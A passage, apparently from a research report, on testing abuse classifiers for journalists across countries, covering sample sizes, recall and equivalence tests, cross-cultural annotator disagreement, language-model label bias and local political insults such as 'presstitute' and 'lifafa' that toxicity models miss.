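A journalist's country is also an imprecise guide to where replies come from and what language they use, both of which might affect a classifier's accuracy. A journalist in London who covers Kashmir may receive most of her abuse from India and Pakistan, in the vocabulary of those countries. The same problem may apply to the five journalists listed under China, who may work abroad. To test whether a classifier detects insults from a particular place, researchers need to record the language of the replies and, where possible, the location of the people who write them.

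India, Pakistan and Lebanon differ in language, religion, media law and much else, so a gap in accuracy between any two of them would not show that a political factor was responsible. Researchers who want to study political settings have to measure them separately, perhaps with a press-freedom rating or a record of whether officials have publicly attacked the journalist.

Researchers would also need many more countries to test whether accuracy varies with a national characteristic such as press freedom. In *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, Bryan and Jenkins studied social surveys that interview thousands of people in each of at most about 30 countries. They found that such data give reliable estimates of the effects of individual characteristics, but that estimates of country effects are likely to be unreliable. The reason is easier to see if the analysis is split into two steps.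 Researchers first estimate a score for each country, then test whether the scores rise or fall with the national characteristic. The second step has only as many data points as there are countries. Bryan and Jenkins report that textbooks recommend a minimum of anywhere between 10 and 50 groups, which here are countries. In the six-country study, a test of whether accuracy falls with press freedom would have six data points, three of them based on one woman each.

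### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so a classifier can be equally accurate in two countries but protect journalists far better in one of them. For example, two countries might each have 1,000 labelled replies, with 126 attacks in each set, matching the average share in the six-country data. In this simplified example, the classifier only has to separate attacks from everything else.

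| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 101 of 126 | 50 of 126 |
| Other replies correctly passed | 719 of 874 | 770 of 874 |
| Other replies wrongly flagged | 155 | 104 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Recall for attacks | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 12% |

In country B, the classifier misses three-fifths of the attacks but flags fewer harmless replies. These differences offset each other in the accuracy score, so a table of accuracy by country would show no difference.

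With three classes, accuracy is even harder to interpret. Confusing a supporter with a bystander lowers the score as much as missing an attack, but doesn't affect a filter that only hides attacks.

The recall column in the six-country table may limit how many attacks the model could have missed, depending on how Wang and colleagues calculated it. If the Lebanese journalist's figure of 0.8175 is the plain average of recall for the three classes, the model caught at least 45% of the attacks on her, because even perfect recall for supporters and bystanders would leave 3 × 0.8175 − 2 = 0.45 for attackers. If the accuracy column is also correct and her replies had the average mix of classes, that minimum rises to about 71%. But if the researchers weighted the three classes by size, the recall figure doesn't guarantee any minimum, because a model could miss every attack and still have a weighted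 recall above 80%.

Publishing recall for attacks would solve this problem, but recall would be estimated less precisely than accuracy because it uses only the replies that are attacks. At the average rate, 5,000 replies contain 630 attacks. If the classifier catches about 70% of them, the 95% interval for recall is 3.6 points either way, even with no clustering. A comparison of two journalists with 5,000 replies each would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap in recall of about 7 points. The journalist with 379 replies might have only 48 attacks, which would widen the interval to about 13 points either way.

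Medical evaluations often have even fewer cases. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a diabetes dataset in which the comparison of recall by race depends on groups with 43 and 31 positive cases. *KAISEN* (2026) examines a benchmark of clinical risk models in which the median subgroup has 308 patients and the smallest has 30. None of the benchmark's 78 subgroups reached the size the researchers had set for reliably detecting a 5-point gap.

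### Unequal accuracy from the same behaviour

A classifier's accuracy can also differ between two countries even when it classifies each kind of reply equally well in both. Suppose it correctly classifies 70% of attacks and 84% of other replies everywhere. Its accuracy is 83.3% where attacks make up 5% of replies, and 81.2% where they make up 20%. This gap of 2.1 points is larger than the one between India and Lebanon, and it comes entirely from the difference in how common attacks are.

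Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this problem is general. Even the best possible model, with unlimited and representative data, usually performs differently for different groups if the groups' data differ. They describe several ways in which that can happen, two of which are especially relevant to abuse:

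- In **label shift**, one group has more positive cases, but positive cases look the same in every group, and so do negative ones. A classifier that does not use group membership will then have the same recall and false positive rate everywhere, while its accuracy and precision may vary.
- In **presentation shift**, the groups have equal shares of positive cases, but those cases look different. Recall and the false positive rate can then vary too.

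Some journalists probably receive more abuse than others, and the form of abuse probably varies from place to place. Comparing recall and false positive rates removes the effect of differences in the amount of abuse but not in its form, which matters most for judging whether a classifier can detect local abuse.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison to find out where a gap comes from. Researchers weight the items in the whole dataset so that it resembles one group in some respect, then compare the model's performance on the weighted data with its performance on that group. For the Pakistani journalist, they could weight all the replies to match the mix of languages in the replies she received. If the model did equally badly on the weighted data, language would account for her lower score.

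That finding would explain the gap, but if the model fails on Urdu, a journalist who receives many replies in Urdu still has a worse filter. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot always tell a poorly trained model from an unavoidable difference in difficulty. They also show that comparisons can mislead when data selection favours some cases. Wang and colleagues selected conversations by length. If this excluded different kinds of conversation for different journalists, the difference between the reported scores and those in everyday use could vary by journalist.

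### No difference found is not equality shown

So far, the evidence that accuracy differs between the six countries is weak. This does not show that the model performs equally well in all of them, because small or noisy studies often miss differences that exist. With 50 labelled replies per country, even a gap of 10 points would usually be statistically insignificant.

Medical researchers often mistake the lack of a significant difference for equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of the reports, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23% used an appropriate test with a margin set in advance.

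An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its starting assumption is that the difference is larger than some margin, and researchers need evidence to reject that assumption. *Suitability Filter* (2025) states the two hypotheses for a classifier's average performance on two datasets, μ₁ and μ₂, with a margin *m*:

- H₀: |μ₁ − μ₂| > *m* (the difference is too large)
- H₁: |μ₁ − μ₂| ≤ *m* (the difference is small enough)

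Researchers can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether it lies entirely within the margin. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains that this is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy between India and Lebanon runs from 0.4 to 2.5 points if replies are independent. With a design effect of 1.95, it runs from just below zero to 2.9 points. Both intervals fit within a margin of 3 points but not 2. With a design effect of 4.8, the upper end is 3.7 points, which is outside the 3-point margin too. To claim equivalence across all six countries, researchers would have to show it for every pair.

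They also have to choose the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin wide enough to contain it. The margin reflects a practical judgement about how large a difference matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine decisions, treats differences in accuracy of up to 1 point as negligible. For a harassment filter, a margin on recall would be more useful than one on accuracy. If recall fell by 5 points, a journalist who receives 1,000 attacks in a week would see 50 more of them.

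Deciding who bears the burden of proof is a matter of policy as well as statistics. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an "optimist", who accepts a model until there is evidence that it performs badly for some group, with a "pessimist", who rejects it until there is evidence that it performs well enough for every group. For an accuracy *p* with standard error SE, the pessimist requires *p* − 1.64 × SE to exceed the chosen standard. A small sample therefore makes a model more likely to pass the optimist's test and less likely to pass the pessimist's. Suppose the standard is 65% recall for attacks and a classifier catches 70% in the test. With 630 attacks, the lower limit is 67% and the classifier passes the pessimist's test. With 48 attacks, the limit is 59% and it fails, although the optimist would accept it in both cases.

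For groups too small to test reliably, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating the question as unresolved and reporting the group's size, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. It also suggests looking at other evidence, such as the features a model uses. In the six-country study, for example, the model relies on Perspective, which does not cover Urdu. This is a reason to doubt the model's performance on Urdu abuse, whatever the score for one Pakistani journalist.

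### A design that separates country from journalist

To estimate the effect of country, researchers need several journalists from each one and a model that accounts for all the levels of the data. Barocas and colleagues suggest mixed-effects regression for evaluations with grouped data. A suitable version for this problem is

log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *b* + *c*ₖ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ₜ

where *P* is the probability that the classifier is right about a reply. The term *b* sets the overall level, *c*ₖ is the effect of country *k*, *u*ⱼ is the effect of journalist *j*, and *v*ₜ is the effect of conversation *t*. The logarithm converts probabilities, which have to stay between 0 and 1, to a scale without limits.

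The statistical model treats the journalists as a random sample from their countries, and the conversations as a random sample of each journalist's. It estimates how much accuracy varies between journalists and between conversations, and a country effect has to be large compared with that variation. Researchers can add terms for the reply's language or the post's subject. Fitting the model only to replies that annotators labelled as attacks gives differences in recall, and fitting it only to the other replies gives differences in the false positive rate.

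With one journalist in a country, the country effect *c*ₖ and the journalist effect *u*ⱼ always appear together, so the data can determine only their sum. With two or three journalists, researchers can separate the effects in principle, but not precisely. Mixed models also rely on assumptions about how the effects are distributed, which are hard to check with few journalists.

A power calculation shows how many journalists a study needs. Suppose that the classifier's true accuracy varies between journalists in the same country with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a study has ten journalists in each of two countries and labels so many replies that sampling error within each journalist is negligible, the standard error of the difference between countries is

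3 × √(1 ÷ 10 + 1 ÷ 10) = 1.34 points

The comparison has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level if the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.8 points. An exact calculation for so few journalists gives about 4 points. The India–Lebanon gap is less than half that size.

The next table adds sampling error within each journalist, using an accuracy of 82% and a design effect of 1.95. Each entry is the smallest gap in accuracy between two countries that a study would detect 80% of the time.

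| Journalists per country | 500 replies each | 5,000 replies each | Unlimited replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 points | 5.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 4.8 points | 3.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

Labelling replies to more journalists is usually a better use of money than labelling more replies to each one. A study that labels 500 replies to each of 20 journalists needs 10,000 labels per country and can detect a gap as small as 3.4 points. Labelling 5,000 replies to each of 10 journalists takes five times as many labels, and the smallest gap the study can detect is larger, at 3.9 points.

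The standard deviation of 3 points is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues do not publish enough scores for individual journalists to replace it with an estimate. Their three single-journalist rows have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so the true variation may be smaller. If it were 1 point, ten journalists with 5,000 replies each would be enough to detect a gap of about 1.6 points. But three women are too few for a reliable estimate, and the model may have trained on other replies to the same women, which could have made their scores more alike than those of journalists absent from the training data.

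Measuring recall requires more labels, because it is calculated only from attacks and most replies are not attacks. A sample of ten journalists per country, with 500 replies each, would contain about 63 attacks per journalist. Even without clustering, and with the same 3-point variation between journalists, the smallest gap in recall that the study could reliably detect would be about 8 points. With 5,000 replies per journalist, the smallest detectable gap would be 4.4 points.

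## How people in different countries label the same post

Adding more journalists and labels makes a comparison between countries more precise, but it doesn't correct mistaken labels. If annotators misread insults from several countries and the classifier learns their mistakes, it can score equally well in all of them while missing the same abuse the annotators missed. In the six-country study, two annotators of unstated nationality labelled the replies to all thirteen women. Annotators from Lahore or Beirut might have labelled the same replies differently. Similar scores therefore show, at most, that the model reproduced those two annotators' judgements about equally well for each country.

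### The same posts in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people from Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the US to label the same 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Everyone labeled identical text, so any difference in the labels must come from the annotators or from how the researchers recruited them. The posts in this dataset, CREHate, are not replies to journalists, and hate speech is narrower than harassment.

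The researchers took 980 posts from an older dataset of mostly North American posts. They collected the other 600 from Reddit and from comments on YouTube news channels, 150 for each country except the US, by searching for targeted groups and hateful terms that residents had listed. Five annotators from each country labelled every post, and the majority vote became that country's label.

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Four agreed on a further 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3%. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) to 83.7% (Australia and the UK) and averaged 78.8%. Agreement on ordinary replies would probably be higher, because the researchers chose many posts that were likely to be hateful, and most ordinary replies are plainly harmless.

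Any two groups of five people would disagree about some posts, whatever their nationality. To estimate how many, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two random groups of five and compared their majority labels. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Singapore and South Africa agreed with each other 7 points less often than the random groups did, which chance cannot explain, while Australia and the UK agreed almost 3 points more often. The average pair of countries agreed only about 2 points less often.

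Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore have occurred between randomly mixed groups too. The comparison may understate the effect of nationality, though, because these groups contain people from different countries. Two panels from the same country might agree on more than 81% of posts, but testing this would require at least ten annotators per country for every post.

Lee and colleagues also compared each pair of countries with McNemar's test, which uses only the posts on which the two disagree. If *b* is the number of posts that only the first country calls hateful, and *c* the number that only the second does, the usual statistic is

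(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Singapore and South Africa disagreed on about 411 posts. If one country had labelled 206 of these "hateful" and the other had labelled the remaining 205 "hateful", the statistic would be almost zero. If the split had been 230 to 181, it would be 5.8. The test therefore detects whether one country uses the label more often than the other, but it can miss a large disagreement that is evenly split. Eight of the ten pairs of countries differed significantly.

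The researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common likely cause of disagreement, followed by annotators' personal views on divisive subjects. Sarcasm and divisive subjects are both common in replies to political journalists.

The recruitment and instructions make the results harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through one crowdwork platform for Australia, the UK and South Africa, another for the US and a third for Singapore. Only 3% of the American annotators were in their twenties, compared with 73% of the South Africans. The instructions also asked annotators to consider how others of their nationality would see each post, so the labels partly reflect their beliefs about their compatriots.

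Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of English comments. Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of world regions, and people in Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest ratings on average. Yet differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions.

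Those shares affect how many annotators a panel needs. Averaging over five annotators reduces the individual part from 39.5 to 7.9, which is still more than twice the country part. It takes about 14 annotators to make the two equal. With two annotators per country, a researcher would mostly measure whether those two people happened to be strict or lenient. The calculation covers only overall strictness, and annotators in two equally strict countries can still object to different posts.

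Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) report in *D3CODE*, a second paper on the same data, that they chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them. People said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, but only 2% of the time in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region around China. Fewer people in the latter two regions speak English as a first language, so it seems unlikely that they understood the English comments better. Some may have guessed instead of admitting confusion, and their guesses would look like cultural differences.

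### Disagreement as a ceiling on accuracy

A model that reproduced Singapore's CREHate labels perfectly would score 100% in Singapore and 74% in South Africa. Better engineering could not close that gap while the model gave each post the same label everywhere. Across the five countries, the best such a model could do is to follow the majority of countries on every post. Its average accuracy would be

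0.562 × 1 + 0.255 × 0.8 + 0.183 × 0.6 = 0.876

or about 88%.

Countries disagree more about hateful posts than accuracy suggests. When one country's labels are treated as predictions of another's, the average F1 for the hateful class is 0.76. It is 0.80 on the older, mostly North American posts and 0.68 on the 600 posts from the other four countries. A test that used only American posts would therefore have overstated how much the countries agree.

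Which annotators happen to be chosen also limits the score. If *q* is the probability that a random panel of five gives a post its less common label, two such panels agree with probability 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*). This probability averaged 81% in CREHate, so the average *q* must be between about 11% and 19%. Even a program that always gave the more common label would therefore match a single panel on only 81% to 89% of posts.

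This ceiling can differ by country. Lee and colleagues measured agreement within each country using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.46 in the US and 0.34 in Singapore, so a classifier may score lower in Singapore partly because the labels there are less consistent. Researchers can check this by recruiting a second panel in each country and reporting how well its labels match the first panel's. A classifier score of 75% is close to human performance if the second panel reaches 78%, but poor if it reaches 90%.

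### Which country's labels do language models match?

Lee and colleagues used CREHate to test five language models. The most accurate was the November 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked it whether each post was hateful and scored its answers against each country's labels. They then repeated the test with the country's name in the prompt, for example, asking whether a post was hateful in Singapore.

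| Labels used for marking | Accuracy, no country named | Accuracy, that country named | Accuracy on posts where its five annotators agreed, no country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 80.6% | 80.3% | 95.3% |
| UK | 79.7% | 79.7% | 94.3% |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 77.4% | 92.8% |
| Australia | 78.0% | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Singapore | 74.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |

GPT-4 matched American labels best and Singaporean labels worst. The gap was 6 points on all posts and 8 points on posts where a country's annotators all agreed, so inconsistent labels alone do not explain it. Naming the country changed 6.5% to 8% of the model's answers but did not make them more accurate for that country.

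In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) found the same pattern in models that process images as well as text. They translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers in the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China label the memes in their own languages. On average, labels from two countries matched for 74% of the memes, but labels from the US and India matched for only 67%. One meme with a caption about New Year in Cologne was labeled hateful only in Germany, where people could connect it with the sexual assaults in that city on 31 December 2015.

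The researchers tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in 50 combinations of model, language and input. In 42 of them, the answers matched American labels best. With English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of American labels and 63.1% of Indian ones. Writing the prompt in the local language made no significant difference. Naming the country generally lowered accuracy slightly. For example, naming Germany lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2 points.

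Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results do not show how the models of late 2026 respond to a country's name. Not every system leans towards American judgement. Davani and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the ratings in each region and found the strongest correlations in Latin America and Arab countries. North America was not among the best-matched regions, although the researchers assume that North American websites are the main users of Perspective's English model.

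Training a model on a country's own labels may help more than giving it the country's name. Lee and colleagues also trained small models on the CREHate labels from all countries combined, with a country code in front of each post. For the base model that had done best when trained on one country at a time, this raised macro-F1 from 67.5 to 73.5 on Singapore's labels and from 74.3 to 79.5 on the UK's. But the combined training set had five times as many labels, which could explain much of the gain, and the test set had only about 240 posts.

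Work on African languages gives stronger evidence for local training data. In *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), trained native speakers labelled tweets in 15 languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. A model trained on all 15 sets reached an average macro-F1 of 78, compared with about 62 for GPT-4o with instructions alone and about 71 for GPT-4o with 20 labelled examples in the prompt. But the trained model did worse on hate speech in Yoruba, where it had very few examples to learn from. Its F1 there was 12, compared with 53 for GPT-4o. The researchers advise against using such models to remove posts automatically and want native or near-native speakers to review the results.

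Another method gives the model explanations from local people. For *Mod-Guide* (Das, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), 22 members of the Hindu and Chakma minorities in Bangladesh helped collect 132 examples of insensitive speech, with explanations of why each was hurtful. For each new message, the software retrieves relevant examples and adds them to GPT-4's prompt. Das and colleagues report that the responses fitted the context better than GPT-4's usual ones. The user study had only 15 participants, and the system writes feedback on messages, so its effect on recall for abuse of journalists is unknown.

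### One rulebook or local judgement

Annotators may also disagree because their instructions leave room for it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to deal with this. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write a detailed rulebook and annotators apply it even where they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement and researchers treat the differences as information.

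Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 tweets. The first group had no definition of hate speech and said whether they personally found each tweet hateful. They agreed 73.9% of the time. The second group had a detailed rulebook and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third had only a short definition and agreed 72.5% of the time, no more than the first group. CREHate's annotators had a short definition and a few examples, so they probably relied largely on their own judgement. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition, which narrowed the differences between regions but did not remove them. None of these studies tested whether a detailed rulebook would make annotators from different countries agree.

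A shared rulebook makes it easier to compare countries. If "abusive" means one thing in Finland and another in Pakistan, a difference in recall may come from the definition rather than the classifier. Written rules also let journalists and critics see the standard and object to it, and when two annotators disagree, researchers can look for a mistake or a gap in the rules. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually do not record which rule they applied, and proposes storing it with the label. Researchers could then see whether a classifier misses threats in one country and sexual insults in another.

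But 94% agreement shows only that people applied the rules consistently. Suppose the rules count a message as harassment only if it contains a slur or an explicit threat. Annotators everywhere would label "you recently gave birth, how is your son?" as harmless, and a classifier that did the same would be scored as correct. Röttger and colleagues warn that rules can leave out the views of marginalised people if they have no part in writing them.

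Local annotators can better show how people where the journalist lives understand a reply, but using them is expensive because capturing a representative range of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Researchers also cannot easily tell sincere disagreement from careless answers. If they reduce the answers to a majority vote, they discard the minority views they set out to record.

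It makes sense to collect both kinds of label when testing a classifier across countries. Local annotators could first state which shared rule a reply breaks, if any, and then whether they consider it abusive themselves. Every country's annotators should also label one common set of replies. If Pakistani annotators call 20% of that set abusive and Finnish annotators call 12%, researchers will know that the two panels have different standards before comparing the classifier's recall on each country's own replies.

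### Who should label abuse of a journalist?

The journalist who receives a reply knows things that no other annotator does, such as whether its author has written to her before or whether it mentions her street. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2020 project by Ishaan Arora and colleagues in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. In the Instagram study by Lu and colleagues, hired annotators, not the teenage recipients, decided which messages were harassment. The annotators saw the surrounding conversation, but they would have labelled a message harmless if only something outside that conversation made it threatening.

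*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared labels from members of targeted groups with labels from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. Replacing outsiders with members of the targeted group could therefore raise measured abuse for one journalist and lower it for another.

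Labels from the targets have drawbacks too. Journalists have to reread thousands of attacks to label them, which is a burden, and they have different thresholds for what counts as abuse. If one journalist shrugs off insults that another reports to the police, a difference in the classifier's recall between them may partly reflect their different tolerance. A journalist may also label harsh but legitimate criticism as abuse, which would inflate a count of attacks on the press.

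Having local colleagues and activists label posts is a compromise. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built this way for a browser tool that lets users in India hide gendered abuse. After interviews and group discussions with more than 30 activists and researchers, a core team spent three months labelling batches of tweets and revising the guidelines. Sixteen people then labelled about 7,600 to 7,900 posts in each of Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Most were active in gender and sexual rights work in India, and they had experienced abuse themselves or worked with people who had.

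Annotators often disagreed despite their shared experience. Krippendorff's alpha for the two questions about gendered abuse ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. One reason was that the researchers had removed the names of the people addressed, so annotators imagined different recipients. The team therefore asked separately whether a post would be abusive if it was directed at a person of marginalised gender and if it was not. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later competition, lists these two questions in the opposite order, so anyone who reuses the data should check which answer is which.

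Agreement was higher on whether a post contained explicit or aggressive language, at 0.72 for Tamil, 0.50 for Hindi and 0.35 for English. On the same question, the better of two models the researchers trained had macro-F1 scores of 0.90 for Tamil, 0.81 for Hindi and 0.74 for English. The posts also differed between languages, so lower agreement may not have caused the lower scores. But a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the model handles English badly, when the annotators also disagreed most about the English posts.

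The intended use also shaped what these annotators wanted. Those the team interviewed wanted a user-side filter to catch abuse that platforms' rules allow, and they accepted that it might hide too much. A press-freedom organisation that publishes figures on attacks needs a narrower definition, because governments and critics will look for harmless replies among its examples.

Local annotators' labels reflect their politics as well as their local knowledge. If a government has called a reporter a traitor, some of its supporters may see a reply that repeats the word as fair comment, while her colleagues see it as part of a campaign against her. If all the annotators came from one side, the test would treat that side's view as correct. Researchers can recruit annotators from several political camps and, as Arora and colleagues and Muhammad and colleagues did, publish each annotator's labels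 instead of only the majority label. Others can then score a classifier against each camp separately.

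## Local insults that a model misses and neutral words that it flags

A classifier can miss a word that every annotator agrees is an insult because the word is rare in the training data. It can also flag a harmless reply because the reply names a group that abusive comments often mention. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates both errors with pairs of sentences scored with Perspective. One pair contains "presstitutes", a blend of "press" and "prostitutes" that is a common insult for journalists in India.

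| Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Looks at these presstitutes, again only one side of the story!" | 0.18 | Same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi obscenity followed by "let it go!" | 0.10 | Same sentence with the English equivalent | 0.97 |
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| "ya ALLAH have mercy on those muslims suffering out there" | 0.67 | Same sentence with "people" | 0.36 |

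A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would hide the remark about being Tamil and show the journalist the reply about presstitutes. A threshold low enough to catch that reply would also flag both prayers.

Both errors can come from the way researchers collect training data. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, so researchers often search for hateful words or heated topics instead of sampling at random. In the resulting data, a word such as "Muslim" may occur mostly in abusive posts, and a model can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse. Insults that the researchers didn't think to search for may hardly occur.

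### Searching 73 million tweets for suspect words

Ghosh and colleagues also developed a way to find such words without having people label tweets. They used Perspective to divide about 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 into toxic and non-toxic. The tweets came from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines.

The first step was to find words that are unusually common in each country's toxic tweets. The researchers used a method that political scientists had developed for comparing vocabularies. In simplified form, it calculates

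δ = ln(odds of the word in toxic tweets) − ln(odds of the word in other tweets)

*z* = δ ÷ √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the number of times the word occurs in each set. Suppose that a word occurs 300 times among a million words of toxic tweets and 1,000 times among ten million words of other tweets. It is three times as common in the toxic set, so δ is 1.1, and *z* is 16.7. If it occurred only 3 and 10 times, δ would be the same but *z* would be 1.7, too low to rule out chance. The full method also adjusts the counts for how often the word would normally occur.

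This step also finds swear words that are common everywhere. To remove them, the researchers combined the same number of toxic tweets from each of the seven countries and kept a word for a country only if it was significantly more frequent there than in the combined sample. The remaining lists ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India.

Because Perspective sorted the tweets, the search can miss the insults that the model handles worst. An unfamiliar insult makes the list only if people often use it alongside words that Perspective recognises, because Perspective classes otherwise polite tweets that contain it as non-toxic.

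### Four groups of words

A word can be common in toxic tweets without affecting their scores, for example because it names a frequent target. To test which words affect the scores, Ghosh and colleagues wrote 33 template sentences containing the word "person", with scores ranging from 0.05 for "The person is there" to 0.89 for "Person sucks". They replaced "person" with each noun or name on their lists and recorded the new scores. They then sorted the words into four clusters using k-means clustering, which groups items with similar sets of scores. They chose four after inspecting the results for three to six clusters.

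| Cluster | Effect on the template sentences | Examples from India |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Raises scores, most of all for sentences in the middle of the range | muslim, indian, feminist, communist |
| C1 | Raises every sentence to a very high score | morons, bastards, scumbag |
| C2 | Raises the scores of mild sentences but adds little to hostile ones | presstitute, corrupt, liars, troll |
| C3 | Hardly changes any score | journalist, wife, congi, sanghi |

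C0 consists largely of neutral words that the model flags as hostile, and C1 of insults that it detects. The model detects the insults in C2 only weakly. C3 mixes harmless words with insults that the model misses, such as "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress party. C3 also includes "journalist", which was more common in Indian tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. The word itself did not raise their scores, so it was probably more common there because people often mention journalists when they are being abusive.

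The researchers then recruited 25 local people per country to rate the words, except in Jamaica, where they found none. Each rater classified 50 words and 10 control words as inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive or unknown, so each of 250 words received five ratings. The results mostly matched the researchers' expectations. Indian raters found C0 no more offensive than C3, which suggests that the model was wrong to react to the C0 words. In most countries, raters placed C2 between C3 and C1 in offensiveness.

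In Nigeria, however, raters found C0 more offensive than C3 and slightly more offensive than C2. Ghosh and colleagues take this as evidence that local readers interpret words differently from outsiders. The clustering may be a better explanation. The Nigerian C0 contains "junkie" and "maggot", which are insults in most English-speaking countries, as well as "feminist" and "africans". The researchers also seem to have clustered each country's words separately, since "liberals" is in C0 for India but C3 for Pakistan, even though the template sentences were the same.

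The raters confirmed that the clusters differ on average, but this does not show how many insults the model misses. In C3, a few unknown slurs could go unnoticed among dozens of words like "wife". The raters also judged words in isolation, and the researchers warn that their Indian raters may over-represent the middle class and upper castes.

### Trying to correct the errors

Ghosh and colleagues could not retrain Perspective, so they trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on public comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity ratings. Their search found 150 suspect words for this model. They tried to reduce its bias on the 120 words that occurred at least ten times in both toxic and harmless comments, using three methods:

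- **Deletion:** remove every training comment that contains one of the words.
- **Substitution:** replace the words with a placeholder.
- **Balancing:** train the finished model further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word.

The last two columns of the next table give the probability that the model scores a toxic comment higher than a harmless one, averaged over the words.

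| Method | F1 | Only the harmless comment contains the word | Only the toxic comment contains the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Substitution | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Balancing | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Deletion and substitution made the classifier worse overall without reducing false alarms. The researchers suspect that DistilBERT had already learned the associations during its initial training on general text. Balancing helped slightly, but mostly with words in C1, for which the figure in the third column rose from 0.71 to 0.82. For neutral words such as "muslim", it rose by only 0.01.

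None of these methods teaches a model to recognize an insult it has never seen, and the experiment included only slurs that occurred at least 20 times in Jigsaw's comments. It therefore does not show whether adding local examples would enable a model to detect the insults it misses.

### Insults tied to parties and politicians

Political insults are often ordinary words. In India, "bhakt" means a devotee, but people also use it to mock supporters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. "Pappu" is a boy's nickname that people also use to mock Rahul Gandhi, a Congress leader. Both words are in C3, as is "sanghi", an insult for Hindu nationalists. Perspective therefore missed insults for both of India's main political camps. It did react to "communist", so a reply calling a journalist a communist would probably have scored higher than one calling her a sanghi.

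In Pakistan, a common accusation against journalists is that they take bribes. A journalist accused of this is called a "lifafa", Urdu for "envelope". In the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Joint Statement* (2020), women journalists wrote that officials started attacks on them and that accounts declaring an affiliation with the ruling party then amplified the attacks. The attackers called them lifafas, peddlers of fake news and "enemy of the people". *Twitter trolling of Pakistani female journalists* found that "lifafa" was one of the themes in 239 tweets about four prominent reporters.

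The equivalent in the Philippines is "bayaran", meaning a paid hack. Rappler, a news site that is itself often attacked, searched public Facebook posts from January to October 2021 for words commonly used against journalists. Attacks increased in the second half of the year and were especially frequent in October, when candidates registered for the 2022 elections. Supporters of the Marcos family and of President Rodrigo Duterte wrote many of the October posts. They often called journalists "yellow", the campaign colour of the rival Aquino family and its Liberal Party.

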